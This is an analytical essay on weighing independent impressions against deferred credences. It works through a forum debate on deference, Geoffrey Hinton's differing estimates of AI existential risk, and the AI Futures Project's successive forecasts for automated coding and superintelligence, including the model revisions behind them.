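A commenter on *Ingroup deference*, an EA Forum post about when members of a community should trust one another, argued against ever using deferred credences in decisions. In the commenter's example, someone thinks her plan has a 90% chance of working and will earn $1,000 if it does, while experts give it a 10% chance and expect it to earn $100 if it works. If she trusts herself and the experts equally, she may average the probabilities to 50% and the payoffs to $550, and value the plan at $275. But the plan is worth $900 by her estimates and $10 by the experts', and the average of those values is $455.

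The post's author replied that success and payoff can be related in any decision, with or without deference. Someone who sees the corner of a buried object may think it is easier to dig up if it is a treasure chest than if it is a boulder, and valuable only if it is a chest. The $455 is what a person gets by giving herself and the experts equal credence and calculating correctly: 0.5 × 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.5 × 0.1 × $100. The $275 comes from averaging two related quantities separately before multiplying them, which is the same mistake as multiplying the probabilities of Ruth's premises without updating the later ones. The example is therefore a good argument against compressing a disagreement into one probability before making a decision, but it fails as an argument against deferring.

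The commenter also complained that nobody who favours deference has a principled way to decide when to act on their own judgement against most of humanity. Lewis answers this sort of worry by saying that people can investigate unpopular ideas while expecting most of those ideas to be wrong. He quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for his own view of monetary policy to help his profession find the truth, but says that an economist made dictator should carry out the consensus policy. Lewis concedes that most people may find it hard to spend years on an idea they expect to fail, and that good researchers may have to be overconfident.

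The case for deferring is strongest when one person's decision can bind everyone else. Freitas-Groff (2017), in *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, summarises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on the "unilateralist's curse". When several people share a goal, and each can act alone after judging independently whether the action would help, the most optimistic of them will act, so the group acts too often. If five scientists have each discovered a dangerous technology, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly thinking it safe to publish, the chance that at least one publishes is 67%. An AI company deciding whether to release a system that others have held back faces the same problem, and should give weight to their decisions.

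### Influence that nobody can remove

Critics doubt that anyone can form an opinion free of other people's influence. A commenter on Grace's post noted that a first estimate of 20% already contains beliefs absorbed from other people on related questions. Someone who thinks 20% but expects a friend to say 60% may also offer 40% before the friend has spoken. Doing this often makes her recorded "impressions" more accurate but less useful for learning what she would add to other people's views.

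Barnett's account partly solves this problem, because a person can form an inclination without imagining a life in which she never heard other opinions. She has to judge the evidence that remains after setting aside those opinions and whatever rests only on them. She may still do this badly. A forecaster who has read that several earlier estimates were exactly 5%, as participants in the 2022 tournament had, can't be sure that those estimates didn't influence her own 4%.

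Partial independence still helps. If forecasters who try to set others' views aside reduce the correlation between their errors from 0.5 to 0.25, the smallest error a very large group can reach falls from 71% to 50% of one person's error. Writing down a number before reading anyone else's takes little effort and probably helps more than trying to forget theirs afterwards.

The other main objection concerns communities whose members mostly listen to one another. Suppose Ruth, at 9%, has five colleagues who all say 20%. If she gives each of them the same weight as herself, she moves to about 18%. But if four of them took the number from the fifth, she should count the five as one opinion and move only to 14.5%. Lewis complained in 2017 that the effective altruism movement had this problem, and that its members preached independent thinking to outsiders but deferred heavily to a few admired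 people inside.

*Ingroup deference* starts from the same concern. Its author had long held that members of the movement should defer to each other no more than to anybody else, because deferring inside a group creates echo chambers. He looked for a better rule because the movement seemed to have been ahead of most people on Covid and AI progress. He proposes that members ask how an unusual belief arose. If the community started with ordinary opinions and changed them after doing research, a member who watched this happen has a reason to move toward the community's opinions. If those opinions were unusual from the start, she should move toward everyone else's.

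His argument draws on a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann published in 1976. Suppose two people start with the same probabilities and both update by the rules of probability. If all of this is common knowledge, meaning that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on, they cannot knowingly hold different credences in the same event. So when reasonable people keep disagreeing openly, either they started from different assumptions or at least one doubts the other's reasoning. A member who knows her community's history has some evidence about which explanation applies, and outsiders may lack it.

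A reader objected that members of the movement are by temperament open to ideas that sound like science fiction, and that such ideas keep coming true, so a member should trust even her initial opinions. The author replied that outsiders can see this track record too. A member who gives it more weight than outsiders do needs a reason to think she has judged it better.

The rule is hard to apply to AI risk. Some people in the movement were sceptics until they studied the arguments, while others joined because they were already worried, and the two groups give similar numbers. A survey that asked each person for an early estimate and a current one would help to tell the groups apart, provided that people remembered their early estimates accurately.

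## Geoffrey Hinton's two figures

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies most of today's AI, once gave his independent impression and his deferred belief in the same answer. He did so about 38 minutes into "Q&A with Geoffrey Hinton", a recording posted on YouTube on 27 June 2024 by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. He said that he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50%, but that he doesn't say so because other people think it is lower. He added that a plausible figure allowing for "the opinions of everybody I know" would be about 10 to 20%.

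Hinton's two figures are easier to compare than Carlsmith's 5% and "more than 10%" because Hinton gave both at once and about the same event, while Carlsmith gave his a year apart. Hinton did not multiply premises or run a simulation, so the gap between his figures does not come from correcting a model's output or adding routes to catastrophe that a model omitted. He attributes the whole gap to deference.

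### Where the 50% comes from

*Geoffrey Hinton on the Past, Present, and Future of AI* (McAleese, 2024) quotes another remark from the same session. Hinton said he tends to be "slightly depressive" and thinks we "haven't got a clue", so 50% is a good number. He moderates it to 10–20% because other people think we do have some clue.

Having no clue is a weak reason to choose 50% over another number. Someone who knows nothing about two outcomes might give each half, but she could just as well list three (people flourish, people survive without power, people die out) and give each a third. Hinton does have arguments that the risk is high, but he has not turned them into a calculation. According to McAleese, he thinks that more intelligent things are rarely controlled by less intelligent ones, and that almost any AI agent would find more control useful for reaching its goals. He also fears that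 AI systems competing for resources would evolve to be selfish.

Hinton's comment about his temperament makes it slightly less clear that he lowered his estimate out of deference. A person who knows she is gloomy might lower her estimate even if she had never heard anyone else's. That correction for her own bias would belong in her independent impression. But Hinton mentioned his mood to explain the 50%, and other people's views to explain why he came down from it, so deference is still the natural reading.

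It is less clear whether he believes the lower figure. "I don't say that" could mean that he privately remains above 50% and gives a lower number in public. But he also said that he moderates his estimate, which sounds like a change in what he believes. The second remark makes it more likely that 10–20% was his all-things-considered credence, though two spoken sentences are too little evidence to be sure.

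### How much deference the figures imply

Hinton did not say what he thought everybody else's estimate was. For illustration, suppose that his own view is 50% and that everyone else's is 5%. If he takes a plain weighted average and gives other people a weight of w, his final figure is:

50% × (1 − w) + 5% × w

To reach 20%, he has to move 30 of the 45 points between the two views, so w is about 67%. To reach 10%, he has to move 40 points, so w is about 89%. He would also get 20% by averaging his own estimate with two other people's estimates of 5%, and 10% by averaging it with eight such estimates.

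Averaging log-odds gives smaller weights. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so 50% is 1 to 1, 20% is 1 to 4, 10% is 1 to 9 and 5% is 1 to 19. The log-odds are the natural logarithms of these ratios, which are 0, −1.39, −2.20 and −2.94. Moving from 50% to 20% covers 1.39 of the 2.94 units between Hinton's own view and everyone else's, so other people's views get about 47% of the weight. Moving to 10% covers 2.20 units, which gives them about 75%. On this scale the step from 10% to 5% is about as large as the step from 33% to 20%, so other people's low estimates lower his figure more for a given weight.

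The weights also depend on the two assumed views, since Hinton said "more than" 50% and the 5% is only a guess.

| Hinton's own view | Everyone else's view | Plain average: weight on others to reach 20% | Plain average: to reach 10% | Log-odds: to reach 20% | Log-odds: to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 67% | 89% | 47% | 75% |
| 60% | 5% | 73% | 91% | 53% | 78% |
| 50% | 1% | 61% | 82% | 30% | 48% |
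| 50% | 10% | 75% | 100% | 63% | 100% |

In the last row, Hinton could reach 10% only by giving up his own view completely. But 10% is probably too high for a typical AI researcher. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites a 2022 survey of 738 people who had attended two leading AI conferences. Of those who answered, 48% saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction, so the median answer was below 10%. Hinton's acquaintances may be either more or less worried than conference attendees.

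The opinions Hinton takes into account include both extremes. According to McAleese, he mentioned Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him and puts the risk near zero, and Yudkowsky, who thinks that superintelligent AI would almost certainly cause extinction. A plain average of Hinton's 50%, a figure near zero and one near 100% is about 50%. To get down to 10–20%, he must have given weight mostly to people on the sceptical side.

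A person who defers this heavily will publish nearly the same number even if he changes his mind. Suppose Hinton uses a weighted average that gives others 89% of the weight, and they stay at 5%. For his final figure to rise from 10% to 15%, his own view would have to go from 50% to 95%. His final figure would also rise to 15% if his own view stayed at 50% and everyone else moved from 5% to about 11%.

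### Each figure on its own

Yudkowsky and Soares's website has only the higher figure, 50%. The page presents it as one of Hinton's "personal estimates" and stops before he explains why he doesn't usually give it. The label is accurate, since this was his own view before he deferred to anyone, but a reader who sees nothing else will assume he still believed it after hearing everyone out. The compilers knew the recording, because a footnote corrects Hinton's earlier claim in it that Yudkowsky is 99.999% confident of disaster. The page also includes a warning against treating such numbers as close to reality.

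An online video about frightened AI scientists used the same half of the remark. Its reference list, *Sources for “You have no idea how terrified AI scientists actually are”*, cites a clip on X instead of METR's recording. Someone who works from a short clip may never learn that a second figure follows.

Journalists usually give only the lower figure. In late December 2024, after Hinton spoke to the BBC, the Guardian reported that he had raised his estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity within three decades to 10–20%. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* repeats the range and timeframe without mentioning that he had once put his own estimate above 50%.

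Newspapers reported an increase from the figure of about 10% that Hinton gave in 2023. But he had already said 10–20% in the METR recording, six months before those stories, so his stated odds had changed before the interview. His own view may not have become more pessimistic by then. If he was already deferring to his acquaintances in 2023, they may have become more worried, or he may have chosen to give a range instead of a single number.

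The 10–20% figure is the better guide to what Hinton believed in 2024, all things considered, while the 50% is better for combining his judgement with other people's. If nine people think the risk is 5% and Hinton thinks it is 50%, the average of the ten is 9.5%. If he reports 10% instead, the average falls to 5.5%, and most of the information he could have added is lost.

### What he has said before and since

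In March 2023, a CBS interviewer asked Hinton to put a number on the chance that AI would wipe out humanity. According to a partial transcript posted online under the title *Geoffrey Hinton*, he answered that it was somewhere between 0% and 100% and "not inconceivable". The person who posted it could not tell whether he meant more than 1% or more than 10%. Hinton has given numbers many times since, for different events and periods.

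| Date | Occasion | Figure | Event and period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | After leaving Google | About 10% | Catastrophic consequences for humanity |
| June 2024 | METR recording | Above 50%, and 10–20% | The existential threat, no period given |
| December 2024 | BBC interview | 10–20% | Extinction within three decades |
| July 2025 | AI for Good summit | About 20% | AI killing everyone within 20 years |
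| December 2025 | CNN interview | 10–20% | AI taking over the world |
| September 2026 | BBC's *Newsnight* | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI killing everyone within a decade |
| October 2026 | Guardian interview | 10–20% | Extinction within the next few decades |

The METR recording is the only place where Hinton explained how his own view and other people's opinions contributed to the figure. He gave conflicting hints in later interviews.

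In June 2025 he told the podcaster Steven Bartlett that the risk was real but that nobody knew how large it was, according to a transcript by The Singju Post. At the AI for Good summit the next month, the interviewer Nicholas Thompson suggested 20% in 20 years, based on Hinton's earlier public comments. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) shows Hinton agreeing "more or less" and adding that all such numbers are "just gut feelings". The 20% figure lies inside the range he had reached by deferring, although a gut feeling sounds like an independent impression. Either his own view had fallen a long way in a year, or he was still giving the deferred number and loosely calling it a gut feeling. In the same conversation, he admitted that his 2016 prediction that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years was too early by about a factor of three,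 which is a reason to be cautious about the timing of his predictions in particular.

The CNN figure is for AI taking over the world, according to Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ warns software engineering jobs could shrink sharply in 2026*. People might survive a takeover, so a 10–20% chance of takeover is a milder claim than a 10–20% chance of extinction. Although his range did not change, Hinton said in the same interview that he was probably more worried than before, because AI had progressed faster than he expected.

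On *Newsnight*, Hinton was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and had warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. NDTV Profit's *10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable* (2026) reports that the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, asked Hinton whether he thought the chance was greater than 10%. He said that nobody knew how to estimate it but that 10% seemed reasonable. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* adds that he thought it would be "very foolish" to assume 1%. He could call someone else's estimate reasonable without holding it himself, so we can't infer either of his own numbers from this answer.

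Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026) reports that he also told *Newsnight* he used to think in terms of 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or less. He seems to have meant the time until AI is smarter than people. The same percentage implies a higher yearly risk over a shorter period. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% chance over 30 years would be about 0.35% a year, while 10% over 10 years would be about 1.05%. That higher rate would also give 19% over 20 years, close to the 20% he accepted in July 2025. The risk from AI is unlikely to be the same every year, but the calculation shows that he could have moved from 20% to 10% without becoming any less worried.

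Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, complained that same month that Hinton's predictions were all wrong and that his number wasn't based on science or research. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, summarises Hinton's reply in the Guardian. Hinton said he wasn't predicting anything, only trying to convey that something extremely serious could happen. He added that nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of overturning.

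Huang is right that no calculation produced the number, and Hinton had said much the same in 2025. But the same objection applies equally to a confident claim that the risk is negligible. Hinton's reply makes the 10–20% harder to interpret, because a number he chose to make people take a danger seriously may not be the odds he would bet at. The reply gives some support to the idea that his 2024 range, too, depended partly on what he was willing to say in public.

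In November 2026, the Hungarian news site 444.hu's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót az AI alapjainak Nobel-díjas* reported that Hinton does not consider himself a "doomer", meaning somebody who thinks AI is bound to wipe out humanity. Someone who put the probability of that outcome at either 15% or 55% could say the same. He still thought that AI could bring a bright future, but that people might turn out to have been better off without it.

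## The AI Futures Project's model and its authors' own forecasts

Hinton reached his lower figure by deferring to other people. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project also publish two sets of numbers side by side, but deference explains almost none of the difference between them. The project is a small research group known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent within about a year. Two of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, also reviewed Carlsmith's report.

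Their figures in this section are dates for automated coding and later milestones, not probabilities of catastrophe. Someone could expect an AI company to automate all its coding by 2028 and still think catastrophe very unlikely. *AI 2027* has two endings, and AI kills nearly everyone in only one of them.

### From coding tasks to a date

The model the project released in December 2025 starts from measurements by METR, the non-profit that recorded Hinton's remarks. METR gives AI systems coding tasks and measures, or sometimes estimates, how long skilled people need for each one. A system's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time or, on a stricter measure, 80% of the time. Horizons have grown roughly exponentially for years. The simplest forecast would extend that trend to the date when the horizon is long enough for AI to replace a company's programmers.

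The AI Futures Project calls that milestone the Automated Coder, an AI system that can do all of an AI company's coding work without human programmers. Its forecasters thought simply extending the trend left out three things. Companies cannot keep increasing their spending, chips and staff at the current rate, which would slow the trend. AI systems are starting to speed up AI research, which would accelerate it. The trend may also curve upward for reasons unrelated to automated research.

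To allow for the first two, the forecasters relate time horizons to "effective compute" instead of calendar time. Effective compute is the computing power that goes into training the leading AI system, multiplied by a factor for improvements in algorithms and data. If new algorithms get as much from one chip as old ones got from ten, effective compute is ten times as high. One run of the simulation then works like this:

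1. The inputs include the horizon that an Automated Coder needs and the shape of the trend. Together these fix how much effective compute the milestone requires.
2. The computer projects the leading company's computing power and research staff year by year.
3. It estimates how much the AI systems of each year speed up coding, and how much that speeds up improvements in algorithms. A shortage of computing power for experiments limits the gain.
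4. Better algorithms raise effective compute, so the next AI systems are more capable and speed up research further.
5. The Automated Coder arrives when effective compute reaches the required amount.

Thousands of runs with different inputs give a distribution of dates and its median.

The later milestones depend mainly on "research taste", meaning skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. The project calls an AI system a Superhuman AI Researcher once it matches the best human researcher at both research taste and coding, at which point the company no longer needs human researchers. The last milestone is artificial superintelligence, a system whose lead over the best human at nearly every intellectual task is twice the best human's lead over the median professional.

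How quickly a company gets from one to the other depends on whether AI systems' research taste, their skill at choosing experiments, improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. In the median case, if research taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of the speed of research would take 20% longer than the last, so the process would slow down unless the company also added computing power. In 38% of runs, each doubling is quicker than the last, and superintelligence can follow within months.

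### The inputs that are guesses

The first date may depend more on how sharply the trend in time horizons curves upward than on any other input. The forecasters expect AI systems to eventually beat people at coding tasks of any length. Such systems would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches, so the forecasters conclude that the trend must at some point become "superexponential". In the model, each doubling of the horizon can take a fixed fraction of the effective compute that the previous one took.

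Small differences in that fraction greatly change when the horizon becomes infinite. Suppose that effective compute grows steadily and that the horizon's next doubling takes four months. If every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 40 months. If each takes 5% less time, this happens after 80 months, and if each takes 1% less, after 400 months, which is more than 33 years. Yet the first three doublings would take 10.8, 11.4 and 11.9 months in the three cases, so it would be hard to distinguish them from a year of measurements.

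In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland described how he chose this input. He asked himself how hard it would be for AI to progress from tasks of one length to tasks of another, without checking how his answers would affect the model. He thought that somebody who can carry out a hundred-year project already has nearly every skill that a 500-year project needs, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires learning many new ones. He also gave some weight to fitting past data, but was uneasy about doing so because he would expect the trend to curve upward eventually whether or not it had started to. He ended up about 90% confident that the trend is superexponential.

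Lifland's interviewer, Daniel Filan, who worked at METR at the time, pointed out that METR bases its task times on people who succeeded. If one person in 10,000 can do a task in an hour and an AI system manages it 30% of the time, the system falls short of a one-hour horizon, although it is far better at the task than nearly everyone. Lifland agreed that the definition has odd consequences. He preferred to define a task's length as the time a typical person would take, assuming the person eventually finishes. The argument for an infinite horizon is stronger under his definition than under the one METR uses to collect the data.

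The other uncertain input is the horizon that an Automated Coder needs. Kokotajlo asked whether a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would be enough or whether it would take a 100-year horizon. The second is 1,200 times as long, or about ten doublings, which would take more than three years on an exponential trend with four-month doublings.

Because the inputs are partly guesses, the model has no single output. Kokotajlo and Lifland each run it with their own inputs, so each has a model median as well as a final forecast.

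### What each author changed in December 2025

| December 2025 | Model output with the author's inputs | Author's own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland: median date of Automated Coder | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Lifland: 90th percentile | 2062 | 2085 |
| Lifland: Automated Coder to superintelligence within one year | 26% | 30% |
| Lifland: the same within three years | 43% | 60% |
| Kokotajlo: median date of Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Late 2029 |

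Lifland moved his forecast for the Automated Coder later for two reasons. First, he was concerned about unknown limitations and mistakes in the model, which is the same kind of doubt that Ord and colleagues had about collider safety reports. Second, the model assumes that progress in training data keeps pace with progress in algorithms, and Lifland guessed that good data would be harder to get, at least where AI systems cannot generate enough of it themselves.

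He moved the 90th percentile by 23 years, much further than the median. A long tail makes sense if the forecasters follow their own rule of thumb that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has lasted so far. METR's trend covers only a few years, and the model extends it into the 2050s and beyond.

For the time between the Automated Coder and superintelligence, Lifland adjusted in the opposite direction. The model leaves out AI systems that design and manufacture better chips or automate the economy more widely. Chips take longer to improve than software, so he added only four percentage points to the chance of superintelligence within a year but 17 points to the chance within three years. He also thought that companies with huge numbers of AI researchers would switch to kinds of research that need less computing power. He still thought unknown mistakes were more likely to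 make the model too fast than too slow, but he judged these omissions more important.

Kokotajlo was unsure at first whether his forecast should be earlier or later than the model's. His intuition was that the Automated Coder could not be more than five years away, given how far AI had come in the previous five. He had learned to trust such intuitions, partly because *What 2026 Looks Like*, an almost entirely intuitive forecast he wrote in 2021, had held up well. The model's dates felt too late to him, but he thought his intuition was probably wrong, and he had already moved his forecast later because of the model.

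He then checked the result against other methods. With a purely exponential trend and his other inputs unchanged, his median moved five years later, to 2034. With an exponential trend and the faster doubling time of about four months seen since 2024, it was 2030. He also gave some weight to a cruder calculation from AI companies' revenue. The leading companies' combined revenue was about $20 billion a year and was multiplying by about 4.1 each year. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world's economic output, around the end of 2031.

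He wanted to err on the side of caution, which pointed to later dates, but he also had private information that pointed to earlier ones. He kept the model's median and gave more probability to both extremes. He put 9% on very rapid developments by the end of 2026 and 6% on artificial general intelligence still not existing in 2050.

Nobody else can evaluate his private information, and he seems not to have used all of it. He planned to revisit the question within three months and expected to shift his forecast toward earlier dates. Under the rule about averages that Carlsmith relied on, a forecaster who expects to shift his forecast in one direction should shift it now, unless he also sees a smaller chance of a larger shift the other way.

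### Why so little of this is deference

None of the adjustments in the table depends on what other forecasters believe. Lifland allowed for errors in the model and for things it leaves out, and Kokotajlo weighed the model against his own intuition and simpler calculations. The forecasts they call "all-things-considered" are therefore close to independent impressions.

The project supports its refusal to "trust the experts" by citing forecasts that conflict. A 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for machines that can do every human job, although the two milestones sound nearly the same. Answers also changed a great deal depending on whether the researchers asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year for a given probability. The project takes this as a sign that most experts had not thought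 hard about the question. Combined forecasts from two forecasting websites gave 50% by 2030, while the most optimistic AI companies talked about 2027 and 2028.

These are good reasons not to adopt the survey's median, but weaker reasons to give it no weight. If Lifland gave a fifth of the weight to people who see only a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2032, his own 50% would fall to 42%. The survey asked about harder milestones, so those people might well give an Automated Coder more than 10%, which would make the drop smaller. Lifland's 90th percentile is already 2085, so a little deference would change his forecast less than the choice of inputs would.

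Deference to other people's views does play a small part in the forecasts. Kokotajlo says that a detailed model is only worth using if one has already asked some basic questions, including whether serious experts think advanced AI is possible. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), the forecasters gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who expected automated AI research even sooner than the forecasters themselves did. They reasoned that if nobody at those companies thought an Automated Coder was possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some researchers do expect it must be some evidence in its favour.

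### The model of April 2025

Lifland bases his allowance for unknown mistakes on experience. The project had published earlier simulations with *AI 2027*, and he had chosen a later date than they gave. They forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", a harder milestone than the Automated Coder. A superhuman coder would be as productive as a company with 30 copies of each of its programmers, all as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast. One version of the simulation extended the trend in time horizons. The other estimated when AI systems would master a set of research-engineering tasks and how long they would then need to close the remaining gaps with human programmers. Its median was December 2028, while Lifland's own median was 2030 and Kokotajlo's was 2028.

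While building the replacement, the forecasters found that the old simulations overstated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. One cause was that the forecasters had unknowingly assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would improve twice as fast forever. In reality, ideas get harder to find as a field advances, so part of the gain wears off. The other cause was how they had filled in the years before the superhuman coder. A company halfway to that milestone in effective compute got half of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale, so if AI sped up research fourfold at the milestone, it would already double it at the halfway point. The new model gives much lower values in between. About half of that difference came from a bug, and the other half from a method that the forecasters now considered too optimistic.

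When the forecasters compared the two models using Lifland's median inputs, the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. They attributed the five-year difference roughly as follows.

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| New input values, mostly for the trend in time horizons | 1 year |
| Less speeding-up of research by AI before the milestone | 2 years |
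| Slower growth in the leading company's computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Treating computing power for experiments as a separate limit on progress | 1 year |

With an exponential trend instead of a superexponential one, the old model's date was September 2028 and the gap was three and a quarter years. The forecasters said that in either case, corrections to the model had changed their views more than new evidence about AI had.

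Lifland took this as support for his earlier caution, since 2030 now looked closer to the truth than December 2028. But he was comparing his forecast with a newer model, not with events. Doubting a model is also not a reason to move in a particular direction. The mistakes in the 2025 version all made its dates too early, but the next model's mistakes could make its dates too late. Lifland seems to have partly allowed for this in December, because he moved less than the earlier error would have suggested. He explained that the forecasters had tested the new model more thoroughly and it was less likely to contain simple bugs.

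An outside critic examined the 2025 simulations and their code and published a long critique. The forecasters accepted several of its points. They agreed that a graph they had circulated on social media did not closely represent a typical model run in which superhuman coders arrived in March 2027. They dropped one of their arguments for a superexponential trend, which relied on the gap between AI companies' internal and public systems. They also agreed that the date by which they expected AI to master the research-engineering tasks did not fit the trend in time horizons, and that they should perhaps have left those tasks out. They paid the critic $500 under a scheme that rewarded people for finding errors.

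They kept the superexponential trend. According to AXRP, Lifland had given it 45% in the 2025 model, the same as an exponential trend, with 10% for something slower. At that time he thought the trend should probably be superexponential but didn't know whether the data gave much support to the idea, and many people, including critics of the model, disagreed. In the new model he gives it 90%. This makes his dates earlier, but he and the other forecasters still arrived at a later date in December.

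### The updates of April and August 2026

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their own forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028. They attributed the change mostly to new values for the model's inputs. METR had released a new version of its measurements, with a faster trend, and had tested several newer AI systems. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the horizon an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. On an exponential trend with four-month doublings, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

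The update gives Lifland's change as "early 2032 to mid 2030", although his December forecast was mid-2032, and the forecasters do not explain the difference. Their chart compares the April forecast with a saved version dated 26 January 2026, the day before the AI Futures Project published a post clarifying how its forecasts had changed since *AI 2027*. So Lifland probably moved his median from mid-2032 to early 2032 in January, and the April update starts from that figure. 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gave Japanese readers May 2031 as the project's new timeline for automated coding, but that date was neither Lifland's own forecast nor Kokotajlo's.

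The forecasters also checked their predictions without using the model. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, with more data, the forecasters put it at about 75%. Such comparisons are rare among estimates about advanced AI, and this one is closer to what weather forecasters do than anything else the project publishes. But it tests a scenario that the forecasters wrote by hand, and the pace of progress over one year is weak evidence of whether AI research will later speed itself up.

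In December, the model's heavy reliance on METR's trend had made Kokotajlo nervous. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) addressed this in their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* by adding two other ways to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. One extends the trend in AI companies' revenue. The other, which they preferred, extends the trend in "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

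A simplified version of the uplift method has three inputs. Kokotajlo estimated that AI currently doubled programmers' speed, that uplift minus one was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder around May 2028.

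Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time partly reflects deference to colleagues. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested about three and a half months, after a correction for one unusually strong AI system. He chose a longer time partly because two researchers he respects, Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, had a subjective sense that the true value was longer. With a doubling time of three and a half months, the calculation gives a period of about 15 months, ending around November 2027. His respect for their judgement may therefore have moved the result by up to six months. Because he applied it to an input, a reader would take its effect for part of the model's output. Ruth did the same when she lowered the probability of her third premise because her peers gave it a lower one.

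All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo was struck that they agreed "independently", which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for each method and used the same model and projections of computing power. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been unconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views, although they tried not to look at results while choosing inputs. Lifland did look at the simplified uplift model's results before choosing his inputs.

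The forecasters again adjusted the model's output by different amounts. Kokotajlo moved its date only one month earlier, because *AI 2027*'s predictions were coming true at about 75% of the scenario's pace, which suggested an Automated Coder in mid-2027. Lifland moved the date later, for the same two reasons as in December. Brendan Halstead, publishing his own forecast for the first time, thought the model was too confident. It gave him a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which he lowered to 60% and 80%. He cited unknown problems and the possibility that AI systems' judgement and trustworthiness would improve more slowly than their technical skill.

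Halstead gave no probability that the model was unsound, but the formula from the collider case gives one possible way to interpret his numbers. If he thought there was a 20% chance that the model was worthless, and in that case would estimate 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035, his overall estimates would be 60% and 80%.

When he estimated the time from automated coding to AI that matches top experts at nearly everything, he put his doubts into the simulation. He gave each run a maximum length, drawn at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit, to represent the automation of chip-making. He also gave each run a 25% chance of having a minimum length of six months, to represent delays the model might have missed. The result is still his judgement, but readers can see exactly what he assumed and change it, which they cannot do with Lifland's 30% and 60%.

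### A condition on the newer forecasts

Since the August update, the project has forecast when each milestone will arrive if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. It had previously implied that its dates allowed for non-technical delays, such as governments slowing development. The forecasters realised that they had not thought much about this, and that some of them had been assuming the dates excluded such delays.

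This makes the newer figures conditional credences. Halstead's 60% is his probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 if nobody deliberately holds AI back. A reader who thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it would get 42% (60% × 70%). The December and April figures are harder to use because it is uncertain which question each author was answering. Part of any change between those figures and the August ones could reflect the clarification rather than a change of mind.

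### The forecasts of November 2026

Less than three months later, the forecasters decided that their model had been badly wrong. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes this to mean that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. In the forecasters' August simulations, fewer than 4% of runs reached that speedup by November, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which gave the fastest progress.

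The forecasters tried several simple extrapolations. They also went back to the full model, keeping its structure and inputs but discarding every run that did not match METR's estimate for November. Some climate scientists treat models that overestimate warming in a similar way. The dates below are for the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which human researchers are no longer needed.

| Method | Date of Superhuman AI Researcher |
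|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the November estimate | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in how much each gain in AI capability speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
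| The authors' own forecast | Likely at some point in 2027 |

The February date is a model output that the authors do not adopt, and there are good reasons to distrust it. It comes from the small fraction of runs that predicted one number correctly, and those runs may have done so through unusual combinations of inputs. When the forecasters also required the runs to match a slower speed for May 2026, the dates became later. They investigated why the model had gone wrong but could not reach strong conclusions. If the fault is in the model's structure, discarding runs will not fix it.

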